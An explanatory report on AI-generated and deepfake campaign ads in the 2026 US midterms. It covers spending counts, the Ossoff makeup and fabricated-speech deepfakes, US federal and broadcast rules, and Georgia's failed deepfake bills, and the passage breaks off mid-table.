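# AI-edited campaign ads in the 2026 Georgia, New York and North Carolina races

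## How AI-edited ads entered the 2026 midterm campaign

The United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, with control of Congress, 36 governorships and most state legislatures at stake. This was the first national campaign in which candidates and outside groups spent heavily on AI-edited ads, meaning political ads in which AI tools generated or altered an image, video or voice. Such ads appeared in three races at different levels of government.

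In Georgia, Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff, who won his seat in a January 2021 runoff, sought a second term against Republican Representative Mike Collins. Ossoff was the only Democratic senator running for re-election in a state that Donald Trump had carried in 2024, which made his seat an obvious target for Republicans, who were defending a narrow Senate majority.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, faced Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County on Long Island. No Republican had won the governorship since 2002, but Hochul won by only about six points in 2022. Blakeman could also campaign against Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist whom Hochul had endorsed and who became mayor of New York City in January 2026.

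The North Carolina race was for a state Senate seat in the Wilmington area, where the Republican incumbent, Michael Lee, faced the Democrat Jessica Bichler. Republicans held 30 of the chamber's 50 seats after the 2024 election, exactly the three-fifths needed to override a veto by the Democratic governor, Josh Stein. Losing a single seat could end the party's power to override him.

### Invented speech, plausible scenes and caricature

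Many AI-edited ads contain nothing that the people in them would object to. Some campaigns, for instance, now use a generated clip of a handshake where they would once have used stock footage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The disputes are mostly about deepfakes, which are AI-made video, images or audio of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. A deepfake depends on a likeness, a recognisable rendering of someone's face, body or voice. Campaign deepfakes fall roughly into three kinds: invented speech, invented but plausible scenes, and obviously impossible caricature.

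Some ads used AI to show opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a fabricated monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg reported that Talarico responded, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." Earlier, in November 2025, Collins had released a deepfake of Ossoff speaking.

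A deepfake ad can also use a candidate's real words. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, made a deepfake of Talarico. In Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, the committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended it by saying that Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words." If the words are authentic, the ad's claim about the candidate's views may be accurate even though the recording is fake, but the ad-maker still chose the tone and facial expression.

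Some AI-edited ads use invented but plausible scenes, which need no speech. The New York Times, in a passage reprinted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), described Republican ads that placed opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Politicians of the same party do meet and pose together, so nothing in the picture shows that it is fake, and viewers are left to infer an alliance. The picture is no evidence of whether that alliance is real, exaggerated or imaginary. Blakeman's invented scenes of Hochul with Mamdani are plausible in this way. The shots of Ossoff undergoing cosmetic procedures are arguably plausible too, since the events could have happened, though the ads use them to mock him.

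Some AI-edited ads are caricatures and aren't presented as real footage. Lee's ad twisted Bichler into a yoga pose nobody could hold. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) mentions another example, an attack on Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates in the style of a video game. Viewers who understand that the picture is a joke have not been misled about any event, but the joke can still contain a factual claim. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) examines an online ad from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit. It showed Talarico dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few people would mistake this for a recording, but the lyrics still attribute positions to him, so the ad combines visual caricature with invented speech.

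### How a campaign makes one

An ad-maker starts with photographs and video of the target, which are plentiful for public figures. She gives a few of them to an image generator with a text prompt describing the scene, and picks the best of many results. A video generator then animates that image into a clip a few seconds long. If the target needs to speak, a voice-cloning tool uses recordings of speeches or interviews to generate speech from a script in the target's voice, and other software matches the lip movements to the sound. Some newer models generate picture and sound together. An editor joins the clips and adds narration, captions and the notice saying who paid for the ad.

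A conventional thirty-second ad with staged scenes needs actors, a location, a camera crew and time to shoot, or at least a licence for stock footage. AI tools remove most of that expense. They also let ad-makers show an opponent in an embarrassing scene that the opponent would never agree to film. Before, ad-makers had to settle for lookalikes, photomontage and unflattering news clips.

Republicans told Axios in April that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, also called them cheaper, and harder for voters to spot. Speed probably matters as much as money. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, notes that the election calendar sets campaigns' deadlines, and a team that can make an ad without filming can answer an opponent much sooner.

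Political professionals were also already using AI at work. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that Greenwood cites, 83 percent used it at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Much of that use was for drafting scripts, analysing data and writing fundraising emails. Making video was a further step, and some operatives warned Axios that voters might dismiss the ads as "AI slop" or conclude that the sponsor was dishonest. Even after the election, Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

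### Counting the ads

The standard figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks political advertising. On 28 May it reported that $19.7 million had been spent on 33 AI-edited ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reported 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), published on 15 October, put the total at $137 million. Rogelberg reports that this total covers 220 ads through 11 October, and Greenwood adds that they ran in 34 states. For the 2024 cycle, the group had found less than $50,000 in spending on such ads.

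A last figure, $187 million, appeared after the election. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) took it from an article by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute. It is less certain than the others because Wesleyan Media Project releases up to 30 October do not confirm it, but it appears to continue the same series. Deck describes it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which fits Wesleyan's baseline of under $50,000, and an extra $50 million in the last three weeks of a campaign is plausible.

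| Date (2026) | Ads | Spending | Republican share | Democratic share | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending | 69% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads | 73% |
| 12 November, from Deck | not given | $187 million | 90% of ads | not given | not given |

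The Republican column includes the party's candidates and the outside groups that support it. The remainder, after both parties' shares, belongs to independent candidates and groups advertising on issues.

Wesleyan's researchers find the ads by following news reports of AI-generated ads, searching for ads with a disclaimer that AI was used, and having their own coders flag suspicious visuals, which the team then tries to confirm. For each ad, they take an estimate of what the sponsor spent on showing it from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising on broadcast television, streaming services and digital platforms.

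For these reasons, the count is a minimum, as the group stresses. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said in May that his team could catch "the obvious deepfakes" but that less obvious uses of AI get past the coders. His example of an obvious deepfake was an ad in the race for governor of Maine that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. An ad with a generated crowd or street scene will probably never be listed if it has no disclaimer and no reporter writes about it.

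The dollar figures cover airtime and placement, not production, so they don't reflect any savings from making an ad with AI. They include the full cost of airing a thirty-second ad even if only two seconds of it are AI-generated. They exclude videos that campaigns post on their own social media accounts without paying to promote them, even if millions of people watch. The money is therefore a poor guide to how many people saw AI-made images. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put spending on all political ads for the cycle above $7 billion in late October, so the $137 million was roughly 2 percent of all political ad spending.

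The use of AI-edited ads surged, but it is unclear how fast. In May the staff coding had just begun, and Wesleyan Media Project warned that it was not up to date, so some of the increase from 33 ads to 164 must come from better detection. But better detection cannot easily explain why 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April. Between the September and October reports, the list gained another 56 ads and about $57 million in little more than five weeks.

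The same caution applies to disclaimers. The share of listed ads carrying one fell from 48 percent in May to 31 percent in September and 27 percent in October. But the researchers find ads partly by their disclaimers, and they relied on this more in May, when they had little staff coding to draw on. Part of the fall may therefore reflect the list taking in more unlabelled ads. The October figure probably still overstates how often sponsors disclosed, because the researchers are more likely to miss an ad with no disclaimer. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending.

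The party gap was already present in May and has since widened, and it is too large to be an artifact of the method. The post-election figure of 90 percent makes more sense as the Republican share of spending, which was already 88 percent in October, than as the Republican share of ads. For the share of ads to rise from 81 to 90 percent, the Republican side would have had to add about 200 new ads in three weeks while nobody else added any.

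Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, attributes the gap to the Republican Party's warmer view of the technology. He told Rogelberg that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new tactic, and that with Trump openly backing the building of AI infrastructure, Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favourably. Reuters points to the example of the White House, which had released scores of AI-generated videos on social media. Ridout may overstate Republican voters' warmth towards AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites polling in which 22 percent of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27 percent mostly bad, though they were less hostile than the country as a whole.

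### No federal rule on disclaimers

Federal law requires political ads to state who paid for them, but not whether AI made the pictures. The Wesleyan Media Project gave the lack of a federal mandate as one reason its count falls short. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that AI use in politics was still unregulated at the federal level.

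In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, for a rule on deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. The petition gave the commission an opportunity to act before the 2024 election. It relied on an existing statute that bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Public Citizen argued that a deepfake of an opponent violates this statute because its maker is in effect speaking in the opponent's name.

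In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on AI. It instead issued an interpretation saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. The interpretation does not require campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

The interpretation probably does little about the typical attack ad. Whatever the merits of Public Citizen's argument, a law about posing as someone else fits awkwardly with a deepfake that ends with its true sponsor's name. That part of the statute also binds candidates and their agents, and does not obviously cover super PACs, outside groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on a race as long as they do not coordinate their spending with a candidate.

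A second agency, the Federal Communications Commission, came closer to requiring labels. In July 2024 it proposed that radio and television stations announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content. The proposal would not have covered ads that ran only online, and it had not led to a requirement by the 2026 campaign. Whether a sponsor had to label an AI-edited ad therefore depended on state laws, which differ. Greenwood counted 30 that required some kind of disclaimer.

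## Georgia: the ads mocking Jon Ossoff's appearance

In September and October 2026, the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran ads mocking Jon Ossoff for spending campaign money on makeup. The campaign did spend a small amount on makeup. The ads also included AI-made pictures of Ossoff in a beauty salon, but there is no evidence that these salon visits took place.

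### The forklift ad

The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC, posted the first ad in the series to several social media platforms on Friday 4 September, Buis (2026) reported in *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops* for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The super PAC also planned to show the ad on television during college football games, according to Torpy (2026) in *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins’ flagging foundation*. Torpy, an opinion columnist at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, is openly scornful of the ad but describes it in some detail.

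An actor sits on a forklift and winces at the idea of a senator wearing makeup. He says Ossoff spends more on hair and makeup than any other Washington politician, and adds, "I know what you're thinking — yes, even more than the ladies." He calls Ossoff a "pretty boy" and a "phony", and tells him to "put down the mascara and join the real world".

The AI-made part of the ad consists of separate pictures of Ossoff having a manicure, a blow-dry and a facial at the salon. Torpy and Buis describe no surgery or injections, which the phrase "cosmetic procedures" might suggest, and Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, refers to "beauty treatments" in the series as a whole. Solender also found that the ads carried no AI disclaimer and that Georgia law did not require one.

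Combining an actor with AI-made pictures probably makes the pictures easier to believe. A fully AI-generated ad often looks odd within seconds, and viewers judge it accordingly. Here the pictures of Ossoff accompany a man talking about Ossoff's spending, just as attack ads have long used real photographs and news footage. A viewer who is only half watching could easily mistake the AI-made pictures for real photographs.

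The makeup also leads into two unrelated charges about taxes. The actor says that "the dude voted to raise taxes by two grand" and to tax overtime. He is presumably referring to Ossoff's vote in July 2025 against the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending law, which extended expiring income tax cuts and created a temporary deduction for overtime pay. The first charge has some basis, because many households would have paid more in 2026 if the bill had failed and Congress had passed nothing in its place, but Ossoff voted against a large package, not for a tax increase. The overtime charge is weaker, because the federal government already taxed overtime before the vote.

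### The makeup payments

The spending claim began with the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. On 23 July, Ross (2026) reported in *Jon Ossoff Spends Thousands on ‘Makeup Services’* that Ossoff's campaign had paid a freelance makeup artist in Atlanta $2,887 since February, most recently $900 on 10 June. Ross found the payments in the campaign's Federal Election Commission filings, listed as "makeup services". He emphasized the artist's Hollywood credits, which include *The Notebook* and two of the *Hunger Games* films. The money came from campaign donors, not taxpayers.

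Ross also made the comparison that the forklift driver repeats, writing that Ossoff had reported spending more on makeup in 2026 than any other federal candidate. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had reported $1,837.93 for "campaign event hair & makeup services", and Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan had reported $320. By those figures, Ossoff had spent more than the two women Ross named.

The ranking is less certain than the payments themselves. Federal candidates must itemise what they pay a vendor once the total passes $200 in an election cycle, and their campaigns write a short description of each payment's purpose. To compare candidates, Ross linked to a search of the commission's 2026 records for payments with the word "makeup" in that description. That search misses makeup costs included in a video production company's bill, payments described as "styling" or "media services", and hair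 costs listed without the word "makeup".

Ross's comparison search may also have missed some of the candidates' recent spending. He took Ossoff's payments from raw electronic filings, which the commission publishes almost at once, but his search used processed records, which appear only after the commission's staff have worked through them. Candidates had filed their second-quarter reports only about a week before he published.

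On 16 October, Stiles (2026) wrote in *Sensitive Skin*, also for the Free Beacon, that Ossoff's next report showed another $1,749 payment to the same artist in July, bringing the total to $4,636. This time the campaign listed the payment as "event production", so a search for "makeup" would not have found it. Stiles found it only because he already knew whom to look for. Other campaigns could have similar payments that nobody has looked for.

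Stiles, whose article is written as mockery, suggested that Ossoff was trying to hide the expense. But Stiles also reported that the campaign paid $1,488 to Eventeny, an online platform for managing events, on the same day it paid the makeup artist. The campaign may have hired her for an event, in which case it could reasonably have recorded her fee as an event cost.

The ad's script also went beyond what Ross had reported. He wrote about makeup spending by federal candidates in 2026, but the forklift driver talks about "hair and makeup" and "any other Washington politician", and mentions no period. Washington politicians include the president and cabinet members, whose grooming costs would not normally appear in the records Ross searched. A fair claim would be that, by late July, Ossoff had reported the largest payments labelled "makeup" of any federal candidate that year. The broader claim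 might be true, but a search of campaign filings cannot establish it.

The sums are tiny for a Senate campaign. Buis put Ossoff's fundraising since 2021 at more than $98 million, so the full $4,636 comes to about half a cent for every $100 raised. A critic can still call the spending vain, since that criticism is about character and doesn't depend on the amount. But the payments do not support everything in the pictures. The Free Beacon's two articles concern fees to a makeup artist who works on film, video and print. Neither reports a payment for a manicure or a facial, and having a makeup artist prepare a candidate for the cameras is different from spending an afternoon at a salon.

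### Ossoff's demand and the follow-up ads

Ossoff was asked about the ad on the day it came out, at a virtual news conference carried by C-SPAN. He called the use of deepfakes in political advertising "a slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate". He went on to say that the ad should come down immediately and that Collins should condemn it, according to a rough transcript accompanying Grabien's *Sen. Ossoff on AI-Generated Deepfake of Him in Campaign Ad*. He also accused Collins, whose campaign had released the fabricated video of him the previous November, of using deepfakes to lie to voters.

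He objected to the method. In the remarks that Buis, Solender and Grabien quote, he did not dispute the payments or argue about who had spent more. That was probably sensible, since a quarrel over whether he or Ocasio-Cortez had the larger makeup bill would have kept the makeup in the news, but it left the spending claim unanswered. When Torpy asked Ossoff's campaign about the ad a few days later, it replied that the senator was facing a desperate opponent.

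Collins could have condemned the ad, but he could not withdraw it because the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC, had paid for it. The people who could stop it were the super PAC's staff and the managers of the stations and platforms that carried it.

There is no public sign that Ossoff's campaign sent stations a formal letter, or that any station dropped the ad. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2 October 2026) describes several disputes in which other candidates turned to lawyers, but does not mention Ossoff's. In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, under the state's deepfake election law. Patrick's campaign had run AI-generated ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The campaign later removed the ads, though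 a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody", and it isn't clear that the complaint was the reason. Georgia had no comparable law for Ossoff to cite.

The Senate Leadership Fund responded with more ads. A follow-up was out by 15 September, when Sam J. (2026) celebrated it on the conservative site Twitchy as proof that the demand had backfired, in *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE*. By 19 October Solender was describing a series of deepfake ads about Ossoff's beauty treatments, and quoted lines saying that he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record" and "a lot to cover up". These lines use makeup as a metaphor for concealment, so the ad-makers could apply it to any complaint about his voting record.

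Objecting to an ad of this kind can give its sponsor new material. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democratic House candidate Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over an AI-generated video that made her appear to say things she hadn't said. Walker reported that Van Orden responded with another AI-generated video, in which a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yells "cease and desist".

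Ossoff's critics also questioned his standing to complain about truth in advertising. Buis pointed to two Ossoff ads claiming that Collins "wants to push you off Social Security". The claim was based on a 2025 radio interview in which Collins promoted Trump's tax cuts and said that economic growth would help people "get off of Medicaid, get off of Social Security" and return to work. Buis wrote that fact-checkers found the ads took him out of context. Her article is plainly hostile to Ossoff, but the comparison is useful because it shows that an ad can misrepresent an opponent's position by quoting his real words selectively, which a rule against deepfakes would not cover.

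### What a station may refuse

Whether a television station can reject a false or offensive political ad depends mainly on who buys the time, because federal law treats a candidate's own ads very differently from a super PAC's.

Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934 sets the rule for legally qualified candidates, meaning people who have publicly announced that they are running, are eligible for the office and have qualified for the ballot or as a write-in. When such a candidate uses a station, the station must offer equal opportunities to the other candidates for the same office. The station also has "no power of censorship" over what the candidate broadcasts, because Congress did not want station owners to favour one side by editing the other.

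A candidate "uses" a station when the candidate's voice or picture appears in the ad. Ads from federal candidates nearly always qualify, because a 2002 law requires candidates to appear in their television ads, or speak over their own picture, to say that they approve the message. Another provision requires commercial stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime, so a station cannot avoid an unpleasant ad by refusing to deal with the candidate.

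This raised the question of whether stations were liable for what candidates said on air, which the Supreme Court decided in 1959. A. C. Townley, a Senate candidate in North Dakota, had used his airtime on the station WDAY to accuse the state's Farmers Union of plotting to set up a Soviet there. WDAY aired the speech uncut because it believed the law required it to, and the Farmers Union sued the station for defamation. The court ruled that WDAY had read the law correctly and that a station cannot be liable for words it has no power to remove. Anyone a candidate defames on air can still sue the candidate.

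This protection does not cover attack ads from outside groups. Super PACs have no right of access to airtime, and in 1973 the Supreme Court held that broadcasters need not sell time to groups that want to air their views on public issues. A station may reject a super PAC's ad because it is false or tasteless, or because the manager dislikes it. Since the station can refuse such ads, it shares responsibility for the ones it runs.

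| | A federal candidate's own ad | An outside group's attack ad |
|---|---|---|
| Must a commercial station sell the time? | Yes, within reason | No |
| May the station reject the ad for its content? | No | Yes |
| Can a person the ad defames sue the station? | No | Yes |
| Price in the 60 days before a general election | The station's lowest rate for comparable time | Whatever the station can charge |

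For this reason, campaigns that want an outside group's ad off the air usually write to stations directly. The typical letter reminds the manager that the station is free to refuse the ad, then gives evidence that a claim in it is false. The evidence matters because of another Supreme Court case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which arose from a paid advertisement. Under that ruling, a public official who sues for defamation has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A manager who has read a detailed letter will find it harder to claim not to have known.

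Stations could therefore lawfully have dropped the forklift ad. They would have had to run the same script and pictures if Collins's campaign committee had bought the time and Collins had appeared on screen to approve the message.

Stations are less likely to have faced much legal risk by keeping the ad. The spending claim came from a published news report that cited federal records, so it is hard to accuse a station of knowing it was false. The salon pictures are false, but defamation requires a falsehood that damages someone's reputation, and a court might well doubt that a picture of a man having a facial does so. Stations also had money at stake. Outside groups don't get the discount that candidates receive, so their ads are often a station's most lucrative political business.

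The law requires stations to keep public files on ads about federal candidates, showing who bought the time, when the ads ran and what they cost. A form for an earlier ad against Ossoff lists the Senate Leadership Fund, its officers and the agency that handled the purchase, and includes a one-line summary accusing Ossoff of corruption. Such forms identify the buyer and the subject but do not have to mention AI.

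These rules cover broadcast stations, and the equal-opportunity and no-censorship rules also cover the ad slots that local cable operators sell. None of the rules cover streaming services or social media, where the Senate Leadership Fund also posted the forklift ad. A platform can generally remove a political video or leave it up under its own policies, and another federal law protects it from most lawsuits over what its users post.

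### Joke or slur

Conservative commentators defended the ads as humour. Arama (2026) made this point in the headline of *Hilarious*, a RedState piece, which described Ossoff as "flipping out" over a joke about his hair and makeup. The forklift driver's winces and his aside about "the ladies" are certainly meant to be funny, and political cartoonists have always exaggerated politicians' vanity. In the commentators' view, Ossoff had spent the money, the ad teased him about it, and a senator should be able to take the joke.

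That works better for the monologue than for the pictures. In Patrick's ad about Goodwin, anyone who read "taxes" on the shirt could see that the image was a pun. The pictures of Ossoff have no such signal. Viewers can believe that he really had a manicure and still find the picture funny, perhaps even funnier than if they knew it was fake.

Torpy read the ad as an attack on Ossoff's masculinity. He wrote that Republicans wanted him to believe the senator was "kind of a girly man", a phrase he borrowed from two bodybuilder characters on *Saturday Night Live*. Much of the script supports this reading. The line about "the ladies" is an insult only if makeup is women's business, and the actor also mocks Ossoff as unmanly with "pretty boy" and "mascara". The choice to air the ad during football broadcasts fits this reading too. The AI pictures take the idea beyond anything in the campaign's accounts,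 since a manicure has nothing to do with looking presentable on television.

The mockery is also about class. At a rally in Augusta in July, Collins had called Ossoff a "trust fund kid" who had "never had a real job in his life", according to WNYC's *Jon Ossoff, usually a head down senator, has found a formula*. A forklift driver telling Ossoff to join the real world makes much the same complaint.

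Attacks like this are older than AI. In 2007 John Edwards, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, drew lasting ridicule for two $400 haircuts that his campaign had paid for. His detractors also had a real video of him fussing with his hair before a television appearance, which someone set to the song "I Feel Pretty". The Senate Leadership Fund had only accounting entries to work with, so it used AI to create embarrassing footage.

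Torpy answered the charge of vanity by saying that everyone in politics wears makeup on television, and he wagered that Collins had worn it too. He recalled Richard Nixon, who turned down the network's makeup artist before a 1960 debate and looked ill beside a tanned John F. Kennedy. A makeup artist who had worked for CNN for 14 years told Torpy that makeup was "a technical necessity", especially under high-definition lights. Raw Story's *MAGA Senate hopeful’s ‘desperate’ makeup stunt torched amid blistering ad war* (2026) highlighted two of his Republican examples. Trump reportedly keeps containers of a Swiss brand of face makeup close at hand, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had a Pentagon green room turned into a makeup studio, where, according to a defence official, he applies his own.

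## Georgia: the fabricated Ossoff speech of November 2025 and the state's deepfake bill

Ten months before the salon pictures, Mike Collins's own campaign released a video of Ossoff giving a speech he never gave. Collins was then seeking the Republican nomination in a primary six months away. Georgia had no law against such a video. Two attempts to pass one had stalled in the state Senate, and a third failed in 2026.

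### The video and the vote behind it

The campaign animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait, including the Senate pin on his lapel, and had an AI-generated copy of his voice read a script. "I just voted to keep the government shut down," the fake Ossoff says. He says he wouldn't know whether that hurts farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". He doubts that people who receive food stamps attend his fundraisers in New York or California, "so who cares?" Political columnist Patricia Murphy quoted the script in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025).

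Ossoff did vote against the bill to reopen the federal government, which had been shut since 1 October 2025 because most Senate Democrats refused to approve funding without an extension of tax credits that make health insurance cheaper. Eight members of the Democratic caucus helped Republicans pass the bill on 9 and 10 November. Collins's campaign released its video on Monday, 10 November, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*.

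"Voted to keep the government shut down" is therefore a hostile but recognisable description of what Ossoff did. The rest of the script is made up. Ossoff had explained his vote in a statement on the Sunday, saying that premiums would double for 1.4 million Georgians and that nearly half a million could lose their insurance. In the same statement, which AccessWDUN quoted, he complained that Trump was withholding food stamps. A day later, the Collins campaign's ad showed him dismissing the people who depended on them.

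The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026) reports that the video carried a label describing it as a spoof. Few people watching on a phone would have seen it. Murphy found that she had to open the video full screen and then tap again to clear a caption that covered the label.

The campaign posted the video on X from its main account and from another called Mike Collins War Room. It is unclear how many people watched it. Murphy learned of it when a friend phoned her, incredulous that Ossoff would say such things. News coverage then spread it well beyond Collins's followers. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake* (2025) covered it, and Reuters included it in a national story on campaign deepfakes that also ran in Pakistan's Express Tribune (2026).

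### Collins's defence and Ossoff's reply

Collins's campaign never claimed that Ossoff had said the words. It defended its use of AI, telling reporters that it would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics" to get past what it called lopsided media coverage. It told AccessWDUN that the National Republican Senatorial Committee and the White House also made AI videos.

That precedent is only partly comparable. The committee's best-known deepfake at the time showed Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speaking a sentence he really had said to a reporter, whereas Collins's campaign wrote the words its deepfake of Ossoff speaks.

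Later that week the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked the leading Senate campaigns to promise not to use deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words or actions. Only Ossoff's campaign agreed outright, as the paper reported in *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). An Ossoff aide said candidates would resort to a deepfake only "if they didn't think they could win on their own". Collins's campaign replied that it was "very pleased our ad got people talking" about the shutdown and would go on using "all methods permissible under the law".

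Some of the criticism came from the right. The campaign of Derek Dooley, a rival for the Republican nomination, said that Collins was "shooting himself in the foot", though it did not make the pledge either. A conservative radio host in Atlanta called Collins a "dirtbag" on the air. The state Democratic Party tried to move the argument back to health insurance and asked why Collins supported higher premiums.

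Ossoff had warned of this kind of fabrication at a Senate Rules Committee hearing in 2023. He said that anyone could use AI to show a senator or a challenger "making statements we never made", and that viewers would be unable to tell the result from a real recording.

### What a viewer who believed it would get wrong

Someone who believed the salon pictures would wrongly think that Ossoff had a manicure. Believing the fabricated speech matters more to a vote, because the speech concerns how he would use his office. A viewer who believed it would think he had publicly said he did not care whether farmers or poor families suffered. Bookman, in *What’s real and what’s not these days in Georgia politics?*, summed up the false message as indifference to farmers and concern only for out-of-state donors.

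The format also makes an accusation look like a confession. Viewers expect Republicans to claim that a Democrat looks down on farmers and can discount the claim, but they have less reason to do so when the Democrat appears to say it himself. Charles Bullock, a political scientist at the University of Georgia, told WSB-TV (2025) that voters who already thought Ossoff was a scoundrel would now "hear it come out of his own mouth".

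On the other hand, viewers may recognize the video as fake because the script is so crude. Politicians do not boast of never having seen a farm. Murphy thought the picture was convincing but the words were so over-the-top that a viewer might be unsure. Her friend was astonished by the video but did not assume it was fake, which fits Murphy's view. Bullock and Bookman were predicting how voters would react, and neither had measured it.

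### Three attempts at a law

Two Republican state representatives, Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, had been trying to outlaw this kind of video since 2024. Both had endorsed Collins for the Senate. To persuade colleagues at a House hearing, they played a deepfake of Colton Moore, a Republican legislator who opposed their bill, appearing to endorse it.

The House passed that first bill, HB 986, by 148 votes to 22 in February 2024. It would have created a crime of "fraudulent election interference", punishable by two to five years in prison, according to Capitol Beat's *Georgia House targets deepfakes in political ads* (2024). The American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia objected that the bill could criminalise speech that the First Amendment protects. "The simple fact is fraud is fraud," Thomas answered in WABE's *A proposed Georgia deepfake election interference law could return*. The bill died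 in the state Senate, but a Senate study committee later recommended an updated version.

In March 2025 the House tried again, adding the election provisions to SB 9, a Senate bill on other AI crimes. Emanuel Jones, a Democratic senator who had co-sponsored SB 9, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that nobody had raised election deepfakes with him. Twelve House members from both parties voted no. Georgia Recorder's *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads* (2025) quoted one critic who foresaw "dissenters in handcuffs". The Senate did not approve the new version before the session ended. In January 2026 it formally disagreed with the House's changes, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

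The third bill used to carry the election provisions was SB 594, introduced in February 2026 as a bill on digital identity fraud. The Senate passed it 50 to 1 on 6 March, and on 25 March the House voted 159 to 6 for a substitute that contained the election provisions. PRIA's legislative tracker, *Internet and E-mail Fraud; the criminal offense of digital identity fraud; establish* (2026), lists both votes and tags the bill "Passed". The tag is misleading because both chambers must pass the same text, and the tracker lists no Senate vote on the House version. BillTrack50's *GA SB594* (2026) marks the bill dead as of 2 April.

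The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in May that lawmakers held back because of worries about free speech. In the paper's poll, two-thirds of Georgia Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. But that question was about AI in general, so it is weak evidence of whether they support prison terms over campaign videos.

Georgia therefore ended 2026 with no law restricting election deepfakes or requiring labels on them. The legislature held a special session in June, but the election law it passed dealt with QR codes on ballots (Capitol Beat, 2026). Unpassed bills expire with the two-year legislative term, so supporters will need a new one in 2027. Jones said in May that he planned to try again. By October, *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law* (Rhone, 2026) was calling for rules that reach beyond elections,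 after an apparent deepfake of the mayor of College Park, near Atlanta, circulated online.

### What the 2026 text would have done

The House version of the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 594* had two separate parts, a crime and a labelling rule.

The crime concerned "materially deceptive media", which the bill defined as video, audio or still images that appear to show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did, and that a reasonable observer would take for authentic. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the defendant knew the material was false and published it to deceive voters, for instance to significantly change a candidate's chances. The offence covered only people who work for parties, candidates and political committees. Ordinary citizens were exempt, as were broadcasters and online platforms that only sold the advertising space.

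The labelling rule would have let a campaign use AI-generated content in any ad, "notwithstanding" the criminal ban, as long as the ad disclosed it. The label's text had to be at least a quarter of the height of the picture and stay on screen for at least 30 percent of the ad. A campaign that met these requirements could have run a deepfake on the eve of the election.

| | Criminal offence | Labelling rule |
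|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Within 90 days of the election | At any time |
| Intent to deceive voters | Required | Not required |
| Satire and parody | Exempt | No stated exemption |
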